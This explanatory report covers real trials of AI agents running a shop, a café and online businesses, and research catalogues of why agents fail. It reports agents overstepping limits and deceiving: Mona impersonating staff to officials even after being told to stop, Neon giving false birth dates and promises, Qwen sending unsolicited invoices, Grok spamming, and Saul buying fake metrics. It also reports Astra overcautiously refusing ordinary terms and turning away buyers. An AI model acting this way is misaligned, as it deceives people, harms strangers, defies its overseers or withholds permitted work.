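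The range of goods may be a bigger problem than the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported board games, tote bags and books about AI on the shelves. Axios compared the shop to any other boutique with mediocre home decor. In April, iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* described few customers and two employees with nothing obvious to do. These are impressions from the first weeks, but they suggest weak demand, which accurate ordering and scheduling cannot fix.

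### Mona's café

The café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026 with Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, as its manager. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that Mona had a budget of $21,000 and set up much of the business itself. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas made the coffee and took instructions from Mona over Slack.

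Mona handled day-to-day ordering badly. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas began to display such purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

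Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon, blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, Mona can no longer take it into account. This could explain the repeated napkin orders, and Luna's forgotten policy looks similar. The limited window doesn't explain the eggs, since a manager with a perfect record of past orders would still have to connect eggs with the lack of a stove.

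Mona also misbehaved in a way that could have had legal consequences. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department in an Andon employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. This was a failure of disposition more than of ability, and it could have led officials to refuse the permission Mona was seeking.

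The café was busy in its first weeks. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimated 50 to 80 customers a day and put sales at about $5,700. The café had already spent most of its budget, largely on one-time setup costs. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) found that by November, customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the café's spending on tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) matched or exceeded its revenue.

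### Why the businesses lose money

Token costs add to the café's losses but can't be the main cause. The café would lose money even if Google supplied the model for free. The early figures imply sales of about $400 a day, or $5 to $8 per customer. At that amount per customer, fewer than ten purchases a day bring in less than $80, which wouldn't pay one barista for a full shift.

The loss of customers is therefore the main thing to explain. Many of the first visitors presumably came to see a café run by AI and had no reason to return. Missing sandwiches may have put off others. A dull location or an ordinary menu would have lost customers under any manager. The decline fits all of these explanations, but their implications differ. If novelty brought in most of the early customers, for instance, Mona was never as good at attracting customers as the first two weeks suggested.

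The simulation mostly removes the need to choose what to sell and to whom. A simulated machine already has a location and passers-by who buy drinks if the price is right, so an agent can earn several thousand dollars by setting good prices and keeping the shelves full. The agents running the shop and the café have to notice that few people want what they sell, and change it. They had months to do this, yet the café was losing money in November. This fits the view that AI agents are better at carrying out the parts of a job than at long-horizon judgement. But changing a café's concept also takes money, and Mona had spent most of its budget in the first two weeks.

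Newer models now outperform the ones both businesses opened with. On Vending-Bench 2, Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 50% more than Opus 4.7, one of the stronger models of last spring. Better models might have avoided the mistake with the gloves and remembered the policy. It is less clear that they would have filled an empty café, because the simulation doesn't test that. How much the models' age matters also depends on how often Andon has replaced them since the opening.

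On the other hand, Mona and Luna have help, and an equally skilled agent without Andon behind it would probably have done worse. Baristas stop Mona from cooking eggs in the wrong oven, and shop assistants greet Luna's customers and deal with anything physical. Andon employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, as Fortune reported, so Luna doesn't have to persuade anyone to trust an employer without a legal identity. Both businesses also get free advertising from press coverage, which few new shops do.

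Losses also matter less to Andon than they would to most owners. Barmann (2026) argues in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop has no clear purpose except as marketing for Andon. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson gave a more serious reason for the shop, to show people that AI systems can already do far more than chat. An unprofitable shop can serve either purpose as long as it remains interesting. An owner with other aims might have cut costs sooner, moved the shop or replaced the manager.

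This limits what the losses show about a cap on influence. They are evidence that these agents could not make two small businesses profitable in about their first half year, even with help. They are weaker evidence that agents cannot gain influence at all, because Luna and Mona directed money, staff and suppliers for months without earning a profit. However, Andon gave them that influence and can withdraw it.

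### What a human-run shop would add

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison with people. Suppose Andon opened a second café near Mona's, with the same budget and a human manager. If it also had fewer than ten customers a day, the likely problem would be the district or the café's concept. If it had sixty, Mona's management would look much more to blame.

Comparing one pair of cafés would still leave a lot to chance. Suppose first-year results for similar shops typically vary by $40,000 around their average, and shops run by humans really earn $20,000 more on average than shops run by agents. A study would need about 63 shops of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would cost millions of dollars, which helps explain why nobody has done it.

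Andon could learn a good deal from smaller, cheaper comparisons. It could count specific mistakes, such as unusable orders, missed deliveries and shifts without staff, which happen often enough to compare within a few months. It could also alternate human and AI managers in the same shop, keeping the location and staff the same, though each manager would inherit the previous one's stock and reputation.

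The comparison also depends on which human manager is chosen. Someone who works in the café can see the empty tables and smell the spoiled tomatoes, while Mona depends on messages and sales data. Comparing Mona with a person who managed the café remotely, with only Mona's tools and information, would show how much of the gap comes from judgement and how much from not being there. If that person also ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove, the solution might be a better description of the kitchen rather than a better model.

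## Agents told to make money online

Several groups have given agents real money and told them to make more of it online. An online business needs no premises and no shop or café staff, so it avoids many of the costs that hurt Luna's shop and Mona's café. These trials test more directly than benchmarks whether ability turns into income, because the agent isn't assigned a job and has to decide what to sell and find buyers.

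### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most recent trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), whose results came out on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses from their own ideas, and all fifteen lost money.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business got $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The rules banned cold outreach, which means contacting people who haven't asked to hear from a business. The agents also had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. That last rule excluded much of what a language model can produce most easily. The agents could create helper agents, but people were not supposed to help.

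The table combines Andon's sales and losses with the revenue that Faisal reports. Total spending is revenue plus losses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total spending | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

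Some of Fable's ideas were sensible because they served people who had a deadline and were willing to pay. It sold four reports that builders needed for energy-code permits, for $316 in all, and two orders of same-day funeral programmes for $338. Its other five sales, from a Santa-themed business and a translation service, brought in only about $44.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that left its $5,000 untouched would have beaten all three models, and Astra deliberately came close to doing that. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable option, and Andon thought it reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data. The pessimism was justified for these 77 hours, but an agent that hardly advertises learns little about whether customers exist.

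Five businesses per model are too few to rank the models reliably. One business accounts for about half of Fable's losses, and another for more than half of Astra's. Given how much the losses varied, a test would need about 24 businesses per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between Fable and Astra. Bad luck could also partly explain Astra's lack of sales. At Fable's rate of sales per dollar spent, Astra would have averaged about three sales, with roughly a 6% chance of none.

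The results also differ from those in Andon's simulation, where GPT-6 Astra, a slightly older model, earned about 60% more than Fable 5.2. In MMM-Bench, unlike in the simulation, the agents had to find their own customers, and only Fable did so more than once.

### The price of a customer

Fable earned back about 41 cents of each dollar it spent. All 12 sales in the contest came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640, and its average loss would have fallen from $203 to $14, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. Fable therefore seems to be weakest at turning visitors into buyers.

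The low rate is unlikely to be due to chance. Eleven sales at 1.7% imply about 650 clicks, which would have produced about 26 sales at the typical rate. But the comparison is unfair to Fable, because its websites were only a few days old, while typical businesses have had time to collect reviews and improve their pages. A human founder's new website might have done no better.

By the same calculation, Fable would have needed to turn about 4.2% of clicks into sales to break even, so a seller with the typical rate and the same costs would also have lost money. But once a dollar of advertising brings back more than a dollar, an agent can spend the proceeds on more advertising and grow until it runs out of people who want the product, so a moderate improvement in one skill could turn steady losses into growth.

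Andon concluded that the leading models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. That seems fair for Fable, at least before counting the cost of running the model, which Andon did not publish. It seems less fair for Neon, which got back only 9 cents for each dollar it spent.

### Refusals and false birth dates

Astra lost some business through its own refusals. It would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it filed 21 requests for human help. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing buyers, in one case even though a Santa actor was available in time. A sentence in its instructions might have changed these dispositions. Andon could easily test this by telling Astra that it may accept ordinary terms of service and running the contest again.

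Neon had fewer scruples than the other models. It completed tasks that they passed to a person, but it also twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon's approach saved it some waiting, but it made one sale, while Fable made eleven. This is weak evidence that scruples reduced the agents' sales less than poor selling did.

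### An app and its five new users

Bottleneck Labs, a group that tests agents in real businesses, had already run two trials with far fewer restrictions. In the group's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent called Saul took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already on sale. Saul had $350, an unlocked computer, an email account and unlimited use of the model. Its instructions were to grow the business as much as possible.

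After 24 hours the app had gone from 61 users to 66 and had no new revenue. The headline gives a loss of $447, but Saul's balance fell by only $99.50, so most of the difference is presumably the cost of running the model.

Saul did the technical work well. It reviewed the app's cash, users, subscriptions and release status, found parts of the product to improve, and cited the right places in the code. It then decided its time was better spent finding customers, which was reasonable for an app with 61 users. But it could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta.

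Some of these obstacles had little to do with skill. When Saul tried to pay with a virtual card, the bank's system failed to supply the security code, and Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested this properly. Saul also lacked the login details for a bank transfer. A human founder would have phoned the bank or used another card.

Saul caused other problems itself. It did not notice that its browser had used up the computer's memory, and it lost three hours to the resulting crash. In the last 12 hours it changed the app's price six times, going from a discounted $4.99 a year to free, although a few hours are far too short to learn how customers respond to a price.

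Saul also set up a $99.50 campaign that paid 50 testers to use the app and encouraged them to buy it. Bottleneck Labs calls this buying fake metrics. Saul's balance fell by exactly $99.50, so some of the five new users may have been paid testers.

Saul got further when it asked a person for help. It emailed the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome to ask whether it could promote the app on the group's forum. The founder said yes, and when a bot check blocked Saul from posting, he agreed to post the message himself. Persuasion got Saul around one of the barriers that had stopped it all day, but the favour depended on the founder's goodwill, which Saul could easily have lost by asking too often.

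### Thousands of emails, eleven visitors

The other trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours, with instructions to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a user. The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The models spent about $360 on purchases and cost about $2,800 to run.

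Qwen 3.8 built CodeProbe, a service that checks public software projects for problems. It sent free reports to the projects' owners to promote a longer, paid audit. One developer posted publicly that the report was useful, in exchange for a free audit. So the agent could make something at least one person valued and trade an audit for publicity.

After its email providers limited how much it could send, Qwen found that Stripe, the payment company, emails invoices on a seller's behalf. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Its reasoning includes the question of whether this was too aggressive and the conclusion that it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices after recipients complained.

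Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite CVs and collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the technology forum Hacker News. Some of the people it emailed told it to stop. One recipient, who reported getting about three emails a day, started a public thread to ask whether others were receiving the same spam. The agent would have had a bad reputation in any later attempt to sell to that community.

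Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of the trial, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Waiting makes some sense for an agent that has sent its emails and expects replies, but the seven agents had only 11 visitors in total, so they still had plenty to do. The long sleeps could reflect a disposition or poor judgement. Either way, an owner could probably reduce them with a scaffold that wakes the agent regularly and gives it a list of unfinished work.

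The trial provides almost no evidence about whether the products could have sold. Even if 4% of visitors usually buy something, a site with 11 visitors would make no sale 64% of the time. The agents' paid ads appeared only 76 times, too few to expect more than a click or two. These agents failed at an earlier stage than Fable, which got hundreds of people to look at what it was selling.

The contrast also suggests that the ban on cold outreach did not reduce the MMM-Bench agents' sales much. Agents that could email strangers sent thousands of messages and earned nothing, while agents that had to advertise made 12 sales. A skilled salesperson might do much better with ten carefully chosen emails, but these agents did not use email that way. The two trials involved different models, so the comparison is loose.

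### Raising money in front of an audience

AI Village, a project of AI Digest, gives agents their own computers and a shared chat and lets the public watch them pursue open-ended goals. In its first fundraiser, in spring 2025, four agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

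The most successful agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set up a donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. The agents spent much of the remaining time writing documents and tracking their progress. Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot, and the Claude models declined to tick boxes saying "I am not a robot". Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sent a thank-you message for donors to an address it had made up, and a human had to explain why it didn't arrive.

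A year later, much more capable agents tried again and raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders, about a quarter of the 2025 total. The goal on the donation page was $5,000 (AI Village, 2026). Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to the audience. Viewers were the main donors in 2025, when they could also talk to the agents and help them. In 2026 only agents could use the chat, fewer people followed along, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer much of a novelty.

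The agents also worked under tighter rules. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), a post by one of the agents, mentions a strict rule restricting unsolicited outreach to people. At that point, 12 people had given a total of $320, or about $27 each.

Even so, the agents used their freedom badly. They aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which rarely have money to give. Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. The ability to write that much is a strength of a kind, but Opus's poor judgement cancelled its value. No rule forced Opus to write for an audience that couldn't donate.

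The agents have had mixed success at gaining influence other than money. The project's website describes two examples from 2025, in summaries that were written by an AI model and may contain errors. The agents emailed more than 50 charities about a tool for reducing poverty and got no replies, according to AI Digest. Earlier, they had persuaded about 25 people to come to a San Francisco park for a live performance of a story they had written. They had aimed for 100, and for part of the preparation they relied on a list of 93 email addresses that did not exist.

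### Agents that did make a profit

Some agents have earned money, and the best-checked case comes from the same project. In summer 2025, four agents competed to run the most profitable online shop for T-shirts and similar goods. Afterward, a staff member checked the accounts and announced the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025).

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
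| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

All four agents made a profit, before the cost of running the models, although they are far weaker than the models that lost money in MMM-Bench. They had two advantages that the newer agents lacked. First, they could lose little, because they had no advertising budget and Printful, which made the goods, printed each item only after someone had ordered it. Second, they had an audience. At least one buyer was a viewer in the chat, and others probably were too.

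The agents got a lot of help. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that the agents could use a staff member's details wherever a site had to verify a human. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* describes viewers solving tests designed to block bots. Opus spent more than 75 minutes on a button that wouldn't work, until a viewer pointed out that the name of its shop was too long. But other viewers gave the agents made-up market news, and Gemini switched to squirrel designs because of a supposed boom in squirrel merchandise.

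The agents also kept poor track of their own results. o3 believed it had no orders when it had eight. After the contest, viewers pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in only one size, which had presumably reduced the agents' sales for weeks. Agents that don't know what is selling can hardly tell which designs or articles are working, so these profits owe more to low costs and friendly customers than to good management.

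Trading is another possible source of income, and it needs no customers. ALGOGENE, a site about automated trading, describes a contest in which each model started with $10,000 and traded with 10 to 20 times as much money as it staked. Qwen3 Max made $2,232, while GPT-5 lost up to 63%. If Qwen3 Max had staked its whole balance and traded with 20 times that amount, a price change of 1.1% would have produced its entire gain, so the result is weak evidence of skill.

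*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers a much larger sample and reports weaker results. It finds no sign that its 3,505 agents, which traded their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days, could predict which way prices would move. Many of them could still have made a profit by luck. They all ran on Qwen3-235B, an older open model, so the best current models might do better. A second group of agents, most of them trading with pretend money, lost money and did worse than comparable retail traders.

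### How much three days can show

Very few human founders make a profit within three days of having an idea. They usually pay for a website and advertising at the start and hope to earn the money back over months, as customers return and recommend the product. A three-day trial includes nearly all of the costs but only a small part of the benefits. An agent that had built a valuable list of interested customers by the 77th hour would have received no credit for it.

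More time may not be enough. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, May 2026) describes HurumoAI, which the journalist Evan Ratliff founded and staffed almost entirely with agents. It has run for much longer than three days, but Claw Times reports that it had no revenue and that Kyle, the agent pitching it to investors, had not persuaded any. When Ratliff joked about a company trip, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours to plan it and used up $30. Many human start-ups go a year or more without revenue, so one without any is unremarkable.

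None of the trials by Andon, Bottleneck Labs or AI Digest had a human control group. The closest substitute is a simulation in *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), where models ran a shop that buys from suppliers and sells abroad, using real product data from the trading site Alibaba.com. The best model fell well short of human-designed strategies. But designing a strategy is different from running the simulated business, and neither requires finding a real customer.

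A more informative trial would last at least six months and include human founders with the same $1,000, tools, accounts and rules as the agents. It would also have people choose the idea for half of the businesses and agents choose it for the rest. Within each half, people would handle marketing for some businesses and agents for the others. Agents would build every product, since they already seem to do that well.

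If the businesses with human marketing did much better regardless of who had the idea, the agents' weak skill would be finding and persuading customers. If the human ideas did better regardless of who sold them, the agents' main problem would be judging what people want. If even the businesses with human ideas and human marketing lost money, the likely cause would be the small budget or the rules. The organisers should also record each time an agent refuses a task or a website blocks it, so that they don't mistake a refusal or a missing permission for a lack of skill.

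Profits vary so much that the trial would need many businesses to compare them, but it could measure some skills more cheaply. It would need about 820 visitors each to the agents' and the people's websites to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between purchase rates of 1.7% and 4%. Fable paid at most about $2.60 per click, so each group of visitors would cost at most about $2,200. The organisers would have to spread those visitors over dozens of businesses, because one good idea, such as funeral programmes for people who need them today, can sell well even on a bad website.

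## Failure analyses of autonomous agents

Without a trial of that kind, researchers can look for an agent's weakest skill in the record of a failed run, called a trajectory. It lists what the agent saw, wrote and did at each step. A person or an AI model reads it, picks the step where the run went wrong and labels the error, for example as a planning or memory error. If one label turns up in most failed runs, that weakness may be what holds the agent back, but the frequency of the label isn't enough to establish this.

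These records show more than a bank balance does, but they can be hard to interpret. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program raises an error where it fails, while an agent can make a bad decision and show no sign of trouble until many steps later.

### Which error to blame

Suppose an agent orders supplies for a café. At step 5 it opens the wrong product page, but it notices and goes back. At step 20 it orders 3,000 gloves instead of 300, and at step 30 it gives the supplier an old address. The error at step 20 is the first one the agent doesn't recover from, but correcting it alone would not have fixed the order, because the gloves would still have gone to the old address.

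Researchers define the error that caused a failure differently, so they can blame different steps in the same run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest such error. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, blame the earliest error from which the agent does not recover. They describe a run in which Zhang and colleagues had marked a web-browsing error, although the system recovered from it by switching to a file reader. A later step, which relied on a made-up file or path, ended the run. The decisive error can also fall in the middle of a chain. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), an error at step 12 leads to one at step 16 and then to one at step 19, and the error at step 16 is decisive.

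Whether an error is decisive also depends on what the agent would have done after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that its later actions would become correct too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in any task the agent could have completed, since an agent that made no further errors would succeed. If the agent instead carried on as usual, it might make the next mistake anyway, in which case no single error in the glove order would be decisive.

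Failed runs often contain several errors. Barke and colleagues counted 295 errors in 44 failed runs of one system that handles web and file tasks, or nearly seven per run. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures, which took three experts 84 hours to label. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels, and the best automated method identified the step that caused the failure only 14.2% of the time.

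Those methods used older models, but errors remain hard to locate. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) planted errors at known points in a system that answers questions through several rounds of searching. A model judge and one repair method located only 25% to 48% of the errors planted in the second and third rounds.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it by reading the record of a finished run. They want researchers to return the agent to the suspect point, change one thing and let it continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) takes roughly this approach and found a repair for 42.7% of failed runs, though it predicted some of the outcomes instead of rerunning the task.

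When a rerun succeeds after a repair, the success may be due to luck rather than the repair. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from copies of those states. The copies departed from the original run in 9 cases when tool failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common, because the copies did not include the position of the random number generator.

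### Where agents break as tasks lengthen

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON, a benchmark for studying how agents fail as tasks get longer. They lengthened tasks that agents could already do by inserting necessary steps, such as an extra permission check, or by joining several tasks together. The tasks involved websites, the command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 36.3% of their combined 3,132 attempts.

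As tasks got longer, success rates tended to collapse at some point instead of falling steadily. This happened on website tasks when they were only slightly longer, while success on command-line and database tasks held up to greater lengths. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and finally 7%. Claude's fell from 96% to 4%.

Small independent errors cannot explain a drop this steep. At 93% per task, success would fall to 7% only after more than 30 tasks in a row, and the robots had just three cubes to move. Joining tasks must have created new difficulties. In one run, the agent sent an arm that was still holding one cube to pick up another.

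An AI judge then gave each of the 1,995 failures one of seven labels. Four cover what happens during a run: problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, planning errors and the accumulation of earlier errors. The other three are false assumptions, memory limits (the agent no longer has access to the information) and forgetting (the agent still has access to the information but ignores it).

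| Kind of work | Success rate | Failures labelled as planning errors | Next most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24.1% | 74.9% | Environment, 11.3% |
| Command line | 40.3% | 36.7% | Instructions, 25.9% |
| Databases | 36.9% | 79.3% | False assumptions, 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 42.2% | 94.9% | All others together, 5.1% |

Planning errors are the most common type in every row, but the set-up partly explains the highest figure. The agent had to write out its whole plan before the robot arms moved and could not look at the results along the way, so almost any failure would look like a planning failure.

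Wang and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with experts on 40 failed runs using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.84 between the judge and one expert, but only 0.61 between two experts. The judge could reach 0.84 by drawing the boundaries between labels where that expert does, so the high score is better evidence of consistency than of correct diagnosis. Forty runs are also too few to test the rarer labels.

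Some of the published examples are hard to classify. In two runs the agent found the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, but went to the video games pages instead of reporting it. Wang and colleagues attribute one failure to accumulated errors and the other to lost memory. In another run the agent cancelled an order but failed because it reported this in a sentence instead of the single word the task required, a difference few shop owners would have minded.

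The two models also failed differently. On command-line tasks, the judge attributed 58% of GPT-5-mini's failures to planning and 25% to memory limits. For Claude, the two causes it cited most were environment errors (44%), which include not noticing that a command has failed, and misunderstood instructions (23%). So the leading cause can differ even between models of about the same age doing the same kind of work. There is some doubt about which models these were, because one chart's caption gives the same counts for the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

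Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgetting are the dominant bottlenecks. Their figures support this much better for planning errors than for forgetting, which accounts for less than 3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and less than 5% of Claude's in the breakdown by model.

### What stronger models get wrong

In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of models on work closer to an ordinary job. Their company, Surge AI, built a simulated retailer of computer parts, where the models attempted 150 customer support tasks. The best model, GPT-5.2, still failed about 40% of them in December 2025.

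The analysis sorts the failures into five levels. From lowest to highest, they are tool use, planning, adaptability (changing approach when the first one fails), groundedness (sticking to the facts at hand) and common sense. Weaker models mostly failed at the bottom two levels and stronger ones at the top two. Common sense was the main obstacle for the strongest models.

When asked to find customers in the gold and platinum loyalty tiers, Nova 1 Pro, a weak model, entered "gold" as a customer ID. Mid-level models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which was spelled without a space in the database, and told the customer that the shop didn't carry it. GPT-5 found all the right support tickets but failed to classify one refund request as a return, although the customer had written that the package had arrived.

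A strength at one level sometimes made up for a weakness at another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented an email address for a customer, got no result, and adapted by searching again with other details. This is a small example of one skill substituting for another, which would prevent a strict cap. But Claude recovered only because the search obviously failed. If the invented address had belonged to a different customer, Claude would have had no reason to change its approach.

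Ritchie and colleagues describe their observations of failure patterns as qualitative and stress that the levels overlap. The hierarchy is therefore better evidence that failures differ between weak and strong models than that every model must master the five levels in order.

In a survey of 306 practitioners, 68% of the agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person had to step in. The practitioners set this limit deliberately because they did not trust the agents to be reliable. An agent's lack of skill can therefore restrict what it is allowed to do as well as worsen its results, and the restriction may remain after the agent improves if nobody reviews it.

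### One missing skill, or the whole pipeline

*Beyond the Leaderboard*, the synthesis of 27 papers from July 2026, shows how an agent can be competent at sub-skills and still fail at the whole task. In a travel-planning test, GPT-4 met individual constraints fairly often but produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time. A later reasoning model did so about 10% of the time.

An agent could show this gap without lacking a separate skill for combining constraints. If it met each of ten independent constraints 60% of the time, it would meet all ten 0.6% of the time. According to the synthesis, benchmarks may also exaggerate the gap by giving no credit for near misses. A traveller can fix a plan that is $20 over budget, but an agent that has already paid for the hotel may not be able to.

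According to the synthesis, agents' performance collapses on long tasks in large part because they fail to recover from early errors. In one of the studies it covers, web agents succeeded at 40% to 50% of short tasks but at fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of other activity. The agents often still had access to the information they needed, but they lost track of the goal and repeated themselves.

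HORIZON seems to contradict this, since its judge attributed only about one in a thousand command-line failures to accumulated errors, and no failures elsewhere. The difference may come mostly from how failures are labeled. If an agent makes a bad plan and never corrects it, either better planning or better checking could have prevented the failure. A judge looking for the original mistake records a planning error, while someone asking why that mistake made the run fail records a failure to recover.

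*The Horizon Gap*, which surveys 1,547 papers from 2024 to 2026, attributes agent failures to the whole pipeline, from planning to evaluation, rather than to a single cause. The parts also interfere with one another. For example, a scaffold may summarise an agent's history to save space and drop a safety rule that has not come up recently. The agent then breaks the rule, and this memory problem looks like a bad disposition.

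The survey is a good guide to what researchers study, but weaker evidence of how often each part of the pipeline fails. One person classified all the papers, mostly with automatic rules, and a topic can attract many papers because it is easy to work on. According to the survey, success on a long task depends more on noticing and recovering from failures than on the quality of each step. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reaches a similar conclusion.

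The whole-pipeline view also allows for a weakest link. If the parts multiply, a failure in any of them lowers the result, but improving the worst one still helps most. The survey raises doubt about whether that part is in the model or the scaffold. The same model can complete longer tasks in a better scaffold, and *The Horizon Gap* found no controlled comparison that separates the model's contribution from the scaffold's. A "memory error" may therefore require a new model or only a better way to store and retrieve information.

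### The catalogues side by side

*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), a summary from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes six areas where current AI systems are weak: work that is hard to check, long tasks, messy environments, reliability, learning on the job, and original insight. It draws on expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop. Under reliability, it notes that systems are often confidently wrong, another example of poor calibration.

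AISI asked the experts about barriers to automating most cognitive work, which is much harder than earning money or gaining access. It also mainly interviewed people who expect that scaling up current models will be enough to automate that work. Its evidence on messy environments includes Claudius's vending machine and the AI Village fundraiser, so it does not independently confirm those trials' findings. Some of the listed barriers are also out of date. In 2025 people had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, but by February 2026 METR estimated the best model's time horizon at about 12 hours.

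| Catalogue | Published | Agents or evidence covered | Weakness named most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | October 2025 | Expert views on systems of 2025 | No ranking |
| Ritchie and colleagues | January 2026 | Weaker models, such as Nova 1 Pro | Tool use and planning |
| Ritchie and colleagues | January 2026 | Stronger models, such as GPT-5 | Common sense |
| Barke and colleagues | February 2026 | Older systems, many using GPT-4o | Misreading what a tool returned (31%) |
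| Wang and colleagues | April 2026 | GPT-5-mini | Planning (65%) |
| Wang and colleagues | April 2026 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Planning (47%) |
| *Beyond the Leaderboard* | July 2026 | 27 papers, 2023 to 2026 | No ranking, but stresses recovery |
| *The Horizon Gap* | July 2026 | 1,547 papers, 2024 to 2026 | No single component |

The catalogues disagree partly because they classify failures differently. What Barke and colleagues call misreading a tool's output could be an environment failure in HORIZON and a lapse of groundedness or common sense in Ritchie and colleagues' catalogue. None of the catalogues covers the leading models of late 2026.

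Barke and colleagues, unusually, give separate labels to failures that are not simply due to a lack of skill. Safety rules or outside access restrictions caused 9 of the 44 failures in the web and file system. In a set of retail tasks, 13 of 39 runs failed because the agent did not have enough information about what the user wanted, though a better agent might have asked for it. The agents that tried to make money online met similar barriers, and a catalogue without these labels would list many of those barriers as poor planning.

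### Whether the leading cause changes

Ritchie and colleagues' results suggest that as models improve, new bottlenecks replace old ones. The whole-job tests loosely fit this pattern. In 2025 agents delivered corrupted files and eight-second videos, while the errors Epoch AI found in late 2026 included a badly designed experiment. But the tasks and graders differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

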